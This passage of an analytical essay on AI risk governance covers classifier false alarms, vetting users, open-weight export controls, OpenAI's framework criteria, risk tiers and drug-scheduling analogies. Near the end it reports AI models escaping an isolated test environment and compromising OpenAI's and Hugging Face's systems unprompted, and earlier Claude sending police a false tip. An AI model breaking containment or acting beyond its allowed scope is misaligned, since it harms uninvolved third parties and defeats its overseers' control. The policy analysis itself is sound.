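ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. At that volume, the filter in the first row would catch 2,475 malicious requests a day, miss 25, and raise 2.5 million false alarms. Checking every alarm would take more than 5,200 people a day, each checking one a minute for eight hours without a break.

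A thousand false alarms may be acceptable, depending on what happens to the people flagged. If one false alarm costs c, the filter is worthwhile when a malicious request that gets through would cause harm of more than about 1,010 times c. Suppose an honest user loses five minutes, worth $5. The filter is then worthwhile if the malicious requests it stops would have caused more than $5,050 of harm on average, which a successful attack on a hospital would easily exceed. If the company closed the account and the user lost $500 of work, the harm would have to exceed $505,000. The same filter could therefore be accurate enough to justify withholding an answer but far too inaccurate to justify calling the police.

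Anthropic's choices with Fable 5 fit this reasoning. At launch its classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and the company acknowledged that it had set them to catch some harmless requests. If one session in a million were malicious, a 5 per cent rate would mean 50,000 interruptions for each malicious session. But the user got an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of a refusal, so each mistake did little harm. The classifier that Anthropic added after the June order flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Its 99 per cent figure applies only to the one technique in the Amazon report, so it isn't an estimate of s for attackers in general.

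The average also hides how unevenly false alarms are spread. A filter for cyberattacks seldom flags requests unrelated to security. If security questions make up 1 per cent of all requests and every false alarm falls among them, a rate of 0.1 per cent overall becomes 10 per cent for honest security work. Biologists were worse off in June, when Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to the older model. The restricted version, Mythos 5, was better than specialised tools at predicting how a genetic change affects the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of its own scientists' drug design work about tenfold. A gene therapist with an ordinary account couldn't get most of that help, and some patients may wait longer as a result.

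Developers can reduce the problem by judging accounts instead of single requests, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Under the same filter, an honest user who sends 100 requests has less than a 1 in 6,000 chance of getting three or more flags, while an attacker who sends 100 malicious requests would get about 99. This assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent, which they aren't for a penetration tester, whose ordinary work triggers it every day. A developer that has already vetted the tester for trusted access can take those requests out of the queue, so the remaining flags are more likely to point to an attacker.

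A developer has to keep records to judge accounts, which burdens users as well. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. It said it would not use the data for training.

### Beyond the reach of user checks

Rules on uses and users depend on a developer that can monitor its users. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has no account to close and sends no requests that a company could read. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

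A government could require identity checks before anyone downloads a model, but an article in Just Security objects that this would destroy what makes open models open. An approved user could also pass a copy to someone who hadn't been checked. The US government may have trouble requiring even these checks. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government little room to regulate open-weight models.

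Treaty inspectors would also have trouble checking how AI is used, because most use is private. A chemical inspector can compare a factory's records with the tanks on its site without learning much about its customers' lives. The equivalent records for a chatbot are people's conversations, which may include medical questions, legal advice and trade secrets. Some of these records are kept only briefly, and others are outside the developer's control. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned system that would automatically monitor data while it stays in the customer's own infrastructure. In the meantime, some security customers can keep existing agreements under which Anthropic stores none of their data.

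Inspectors could check the process without reading the conversations. They might apply as a fake company to see whether a developer admits it, submit test requests through ordinary accounts, and compare the number of flags with the number of accounts closed. This would show whether the checks work against strangers, but very little about governments, which would probably decide who counts as a trusted user in their own countries. A state that wanted to build cyberweapons could approve its own military hackers. The chemical treaty also lets governments approve their own sites, but it caps the sites' production and sends inspectors to check. Inspectors have no similar cap to apply when a government runs a model on its own computers.

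Vetting users also doesn't prevent harm that no user intended. When Claude sent the police a false tip about a homicide, it was working for Anthropic, whose staff would pass any background check. Rules on use handle such cases better, because the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems include human oversight and apply whether or not anyone means harm. But the Act classifies systems by their provider's intended purpose, and an autonomous agent can act outside that purpose. A company that sold an agent to gather facts from public websites would probably owe few duties under the Act, and would have no reason to expect more until the agent did something outside that purpose, such as filling in a police form.

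## What happens when several axes are combined?

Companies and researchers often combine several axes because no single one covers every danger. They can list a capability only if it meets every test, multiply the likelihood of a harm by its severity, or rank capabilities by hazard alone and license legitimate users.

### Listing only what meets every test

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires every test to be met. The company keeps a list of "Tracked Categories", and OpenAI adds a capability to it only if the risk meets five criteria at once:

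| Test | What assessors must find | Something that might fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Writing poetry |
| Measurable | Evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm | Designing a nuclear weapon |
| Severe | A plausible route to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Writing fake product reviews |
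| Net new | An outcome that the same actor could not reach at that scale or cost without frontier AI | Explaining how a known poison works |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can remedy | Doing students' homework, so that they gradually learn less |

The last column is illustrative, because OpenAI doesn't match the capabilities it excludes to particular tests.

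The list has three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI measures these in each new frontier model and must have safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company must halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

Under OpenAI's framework, a capability that fails one of the five tests moves to a list of "Research Categories" or drops off both lists. OpenAI made help with nuclear weapons a Research Category in 2025, even though few harms are more severe or harder to remedy than a nuclear attack. It cited the secrecy around weapons design and the need for fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI still builds safeguards against dangerous questions about weapons, but the framework sets no High or Critical level for nuclear help. That is reasonable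 for a company that can't run the necessary evaluations. A treaty body with security-cleared staff could run some of them, so the same capability might pass all five tests there.

Persuasion is no longer on either list. The 2023 framework tracked it, with a Critical level for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI now says that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria" and that many of them need a response from society as a whole. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the need for a wider response doesn't excuse the company from acting too. Whether persuasion meets the criteria depends largely on how assessors describe it. Ordinary political spam probably fails the severity test, while a model that could talk almost anyone into anything would surely pass.

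*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review of 12 companies' policies, criticises OpenAI and Meta for publishing such criteria without explaining why the excluded categories fail them. The criticism is fair for persuasion but a little harsh for nuclear weapons, where OpenAI gives reasons without naming the criterion. OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in its Frontier Governance Framework, but it calls its approach exploratory and has set no detailed tiers.

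Requiring a capability to meet every test makes it easy to miss dangerous ones. Suppose there are five tests, assessors judge each correctly 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A capability that meets all five has a 59 per cent chance of being listed (0.9⁵), so assessors would miss about two in five of these. A capability that fails exactly one test has only a 7 per cent chance of being listed by mistake (0.1 × 0.9⁴).

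Most everyday skills stay off the list, which suits legitimate users. None of the five tests concerns permitted use, so popularity can't keep a capability off the list, as it could under the chemical rule. But the tests also don't let assessors count what users would lose if a capability were listed.

### Multiplying likelihood by severity

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation estimate both how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

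expected harm = likelihood × severity

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, recommend bringing this practice to AI. Their memo follows a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University. It would sort AI systems into tiers such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", using a risk matrix, which is a grid of likelihood against severity. The memo gives these examples of where the limits might fall:

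| | Might be acceptable | Might be unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively insignificant harm | 85% chance | 95% chance |
| Serious harm | 1% chance | 5% chance |

The figures are only examples, but they show how much the result depends on the definition of "serious". Suppose one limit on expected harm applies to the whole grid, and the insignificant harm costs $1 million. The limit must then be between $850,000 and $950,000. A 1 per cent chance of serious harm can fall within that limit, and a 5 per cent chance exceed it, only if the harm costs between $17 million and $95 million. A $1 billion disaster, California's threshold, would be acceptable only if its chance were below about 1 in 1,000. Officials would therefore need several rows for serious harm, each with its own limit on probability.

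Under the memo's approach, a company could also add safeguards to move a system into a lower tier, but should not deploy the system if it still couldn't reach an acceptable one. If attackers can remove the safeguards, as they often can with open-weight models, a very capable system might stay in the unacceptable tier whatever the developer did.

Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is a good place to start quantifying risk. Security teams already record attacks, and small AI-assisted attacks on weak systems should appear before large ones on hardened systems. Loss of control is harder to quantify because the possible outcomes vary so much, and damage to fundamental rights may be impossible to quantify.

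The memo recommends using scenarios where numbers don't work. Risk managers would describe a set of representative disasters, put a system in the top tier if one of those disasters could happen in full, and use lower tiers for partial versions. If scenarios don't work either, they would rank systems by capability, and would again have to decide what makes one capability worse than another.

The memo proposes adding a safety buffer at every stage, with larger buffers for greater uncertainty and higher tiers. If testers put the chance of serious harm at 1 per cent but could be wrong by a factor of five, they would treat it as 5 per cent, which in the memo's example moves the system from acceptable to unacceptable. Buffers correct the tendency to miss dangerous systems, but they also put more harmless ones under strict rules.

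Companies have not yet made the calculation public. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies expressed the risk it would accept as a product of severity and probability. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm with numbers, but it was unclear what probability of that harm it would tolerate. In its newer framework, OpenAI says it estimates severity and probability for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the published tiers describe abilities and contain no probabilities.

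If assessors count only harm, widespread use moves a system into a stricter tier. Suppose each user gains $200 a year from a model and has a 1 in 10 million chance of using it to cause $100 million of damage. The expected harm is $10 per user:

| Users | Expected harm | Benefit | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10 million | $200 million | $190 million |
| 100 million | $1 billion | $20 billion | $19 billion |

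The larger service has a hundred times the expected harm, so a ranking based on harm alone would put it in a stricter tier. But the net benefit per user is $190 in both cases. If new users resemble the old ones, popularity alone can't turn a worthwhile model into a harmful one, or a harmful model into a worthwhile one. The chemical rule errs by moving popular items towards lighter duties, and a ranking based on harm alone errs by moving them towards stricter ones.

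Caputo and colleagues agree that benefits should count, including what people lose when a company withholds a system, but they think nobody can yet measure those benefits well enough. It is hard to predict how much one model will contribute to a cancer treatment, or to compare economic growth with deaths in a terrorist attack. Until measurement improves, they would base the tiers on harm.

This caution is understandable, but it effectively estimates the benefits at zero for now. The memo regains some flexibility by allowing a risk budget, under which a company chooses its own safeguards as long as they reduce the risk enough, so it could pick those that inconvenience its users least. A regulator could instead require particular safeguards regardless of the burden they impose. According to the memo, this may be better while the science is young or if regulators don't trust the companies.

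### Ranking by hazard and licensing the use

Drug control offers a way to account for legitimate use without measuring its benefits precisely. Fentanyl, an opioid used in hospitals, can kill in tiny doses. The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 puts it in the second strictest of five schedules, but doctors still prescribe it.

| Drug | US schedule | Accepted medical use | How people may obtain it |
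|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin | I | None in the United States | Approved research only |
| Fentanyl | II | Anaesthesia and severe pain | Registered prescriber, no refills |
| Diazepam | IV | Anxiety and seizures | Prescription with up to five refills in six months |

Doctors and pharmacies that handle fentanyl register with the Drug Enforcement Administration, keep records and store the drug securely. The agency also sets yearly limits on how much manufacturers may make. A patient needs only a prescription from someone with a licence.

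The Chemical Weapons Convention would treat a fentanyl-like item differently if industry made it in bulk, because large-scale commercial production favours Schedule 3. By contrast, in 2014 American officials tightened controls on painkillers that combine hydrocodone with other drugs, moving them from Schedule III to Schedule II under US drug law, even though they were among the most widely prescribed medicines in the country. Patients could still get them, but no longer with refills.

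Drug law, however, considers medical use as well as hazard. Schedules I and II both contain drugs with a high potential for abuse, and differ mainly in whether American medicine accepts any use for them. An accepted use can therefore keep a drug out of Schedule I, but having more patients doesn't move it to a less restrictive schedule. Researchers have long complained that this can be circular, since the restrictions on a Schedule I drug make it harder to run the trials that might show a medical use. An AI treaty that banned a capability outright could suppress evidence of its benefits in the same way.

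An AI version would set the tier by hazard and the form of the licence by legitimate use. Where nearly everyone has a good reason to use a model, the developer could hold the licence and give the public a version with safeguards, much as a pharmacy serves patients who have no licence. Where the legitimate users belong to a profession, such as penetration testing, their employers could apply for fuller access. For a capability such as designing a more transmissible virus, a government might approve a few laboratories and inspect them.

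Developers already have some of the necessary tools. OpenAI recognises three ways to argue that malicious users can't cause severe harm with a model: the model resists their requests, the company catches them in time, or only trusted people have access. OpenAI also notes in its framework that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability.

Fentanyl control is a weaker precedent for AI models because they can be copied. A pharmacist can discover a theft of fentanyl by counting the stock, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. Most of the fentanyl that kills Americans comes from illegal laboratories outside the licensing system. Open-weight models would leave a similar gap in an AI regime, though publishing them is usually legal.

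### Four capabilities compared

The table below shows which tier each axis would suggest for four capabilities of current frontier models. The ratings are illustrative judgements, not test results.

| Capability | Chemical criteria | Uplift | Severity | Autonomy | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerability discovery | Light | Strict | Middle | Middle | Light on your own software, strict on a stranger's |
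| Virology troubleshooting | Middle | Middle | Strict | Light | Light for vaccine work, strict for a weapon |
| Long unsupervised operation | Light | No rating | No rating alone | Strict | Light for reading websites, strict for ranking job applicants |
| Ordinary code generation | Light | Light | Light | Light | Light for most purposes |

**Software vulnerability discovery** gets its lightest rating from the chemical criteria, because software makers everywhere need to find flaws. Its uplift rating is strict because the best models can help a petty criminal do things that used to require a skilled team. A professional team would gain less, so basing the rating on a different attacker could lower it. The severity rating is in the middle because victims can often restore their systems, though an attack on a power grid could kill people. The autonomy rating is also in the middle, because the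 skill is useful with or without a person directing each step.

The use axis separates cases of the same skill by whether the system's owner has given permission. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI currently gives defenders a brief advantage, a "defender's window". If so, a strict tier that didn't license defenders would do the most damage now, while they have the best chance to fix old flaws.

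**Virology troubleshooting** has fewer legitimate users than programming does, but vaccine makers and research laboratories need it regularly, so the chemical criteria put it in the middle. The evidence of uplift is mixed, with stronger results on written tasks than in the laboratory. Small differences in the quality of troubleshooting also matter. OpenAI gives troubleshooting common failures as an example of its lowest tier for weapons risks, and "accurate and successful troubleshooting" as an example of the next tier.

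The severity rating is strict because the worst credible outcome is an epidemic. The autonomy rating is light because the model only gives advice and a person does the experiment. It would become stricter if someone connected the model to a robotic laboratory, and OpenAI's top tier includes a model that can complete the whole process without human intervention. The use rating again depends on the user's purpose, which may be hard to tell from a question about a failed cell culture.

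**Long unsupervised operation** gets a light rating under the chemical criteria because so many businesses want agents that work alone. It gets no rating on uplift because accidents have no attacker to help, and none on severity until the assessor knows what else the agent can do. It gets a strict rating on autonomy because that axis measures what makes an accident hard to stop. Its rating on use depends on the task, since an agent that summarises web pages can do less damage than one that decides who gets a job interview.

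Ordinary code generation gets the same low ranking on every axis, though for different reasons. Huge numbers of people use it, a criminal could find the same simple script online, the damage from such a script is usually limited, and a person normally asks for each piece of code. The rankings would diverge if the model became skilled enough at programming to find new software flaws, or if a company let it run its own code for days.

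Averaging the columns would hide the most important disagreements. Virology troubleshooting has one strict rating, two in the middle and one light, so its average would be in the middle, even though its light rating for autonomy doesn't make an epidemic less serious. Taking the strictest rating in each row avoids this but puts three of the four capabilities in the top tier. Using its five tests, OpenAI tracks software vulnerabilities and biology, while unsupervised operation remains a Research Category and ordinary coding is on neither list. A licensing system could put both tracked skills in strict tiers and still let the public use models that have them, with safeguards.

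The table also rates each capability separately, which can miss dangerous combinations. OpenAI warned in 2025 that a model with strong hacking skills that could also work alone for long periods might get past the isolation and monitoring meant to contain it. Something close to this happened in 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated environment during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards and compromised parts of the company's research systems. They also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to target it.

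Only hacking was a Tracked Category. Tracking unsupervised operation might not have prevented the incident, but the case shows why assessors should rate likely combinations as well as single skills. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it needs a broader approach that would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment.

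### Who bears the errors

Any combination of axes will sometimes misrank a capability. Over-listing, which puts a harmless capability under strict rules, mainly burdens ordinary users, while under-listing leaves a dangerous one under light rules, and the harm falls on whoever becomes a victim.

Let p be the chance that a capability is dangerous, C the cost of restricting it if it turns out to be harmless, and H the harm from leaving it unrestricted if it is dangerous. If a restriction would prevent all of that harm, and its cost matters only when the capability is harmless, it is worth having when:

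p > C / (C + H)

Suppose the harm, H, is $50 billion. If a ban would cost users $1 billion, officials should impose it when they think the chance of danger is above about 2 per cent. If a licence would prevent the same harm and cost users only $100 million, that threshold falls to 0.2 per cent. Officials can act on weaker evidence when a mistake costs less, which is a strong argument for separating the tier from the form of the licence.

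OpenAI faced such a choice in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. After the Hugging Face incident, it also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that training on hold. It estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

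OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September, further tests had convinced the company that Astra did meet the Critical level. If the tests had shown that it didn't, the precautions would have been an over-listing error. OpenAI would have lost time and money, and its customers, including network defenders, would have waited longer for a better model.

The formula adds up losses regardless of who bears them. A loss of $1 billion shared among 100 million users is $10 each, while a cyberattack that costs the same might bankrupt several companies. Some victims never chose to use the model. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in OpenAI's tests. The burden of over-listing can fall just as unevenly, as biologists using Fable 5 found.

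Users who lose access to a capability know at once and can complain, but nobody knows in advance who will be harmed by a capability that is listed too leniently. Developers lose sales when officials list a capability too strictly, and they may pay for only part of the damage when officials list it too leniently. Caputo and colleagues therefore want governments and public debate, not companies, to decide how much risk society should accept.

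Procedures for changing a schedule can give a say both to people who need a capability and to people harmed by it. In American drug law, any interested party can petition the government to move a drug to another schedule, whereas only member states can propose changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. An AI treaty could let a university request looser rules for a capability its researchers need, and let a company attacked by an AI agent request stricter ones.
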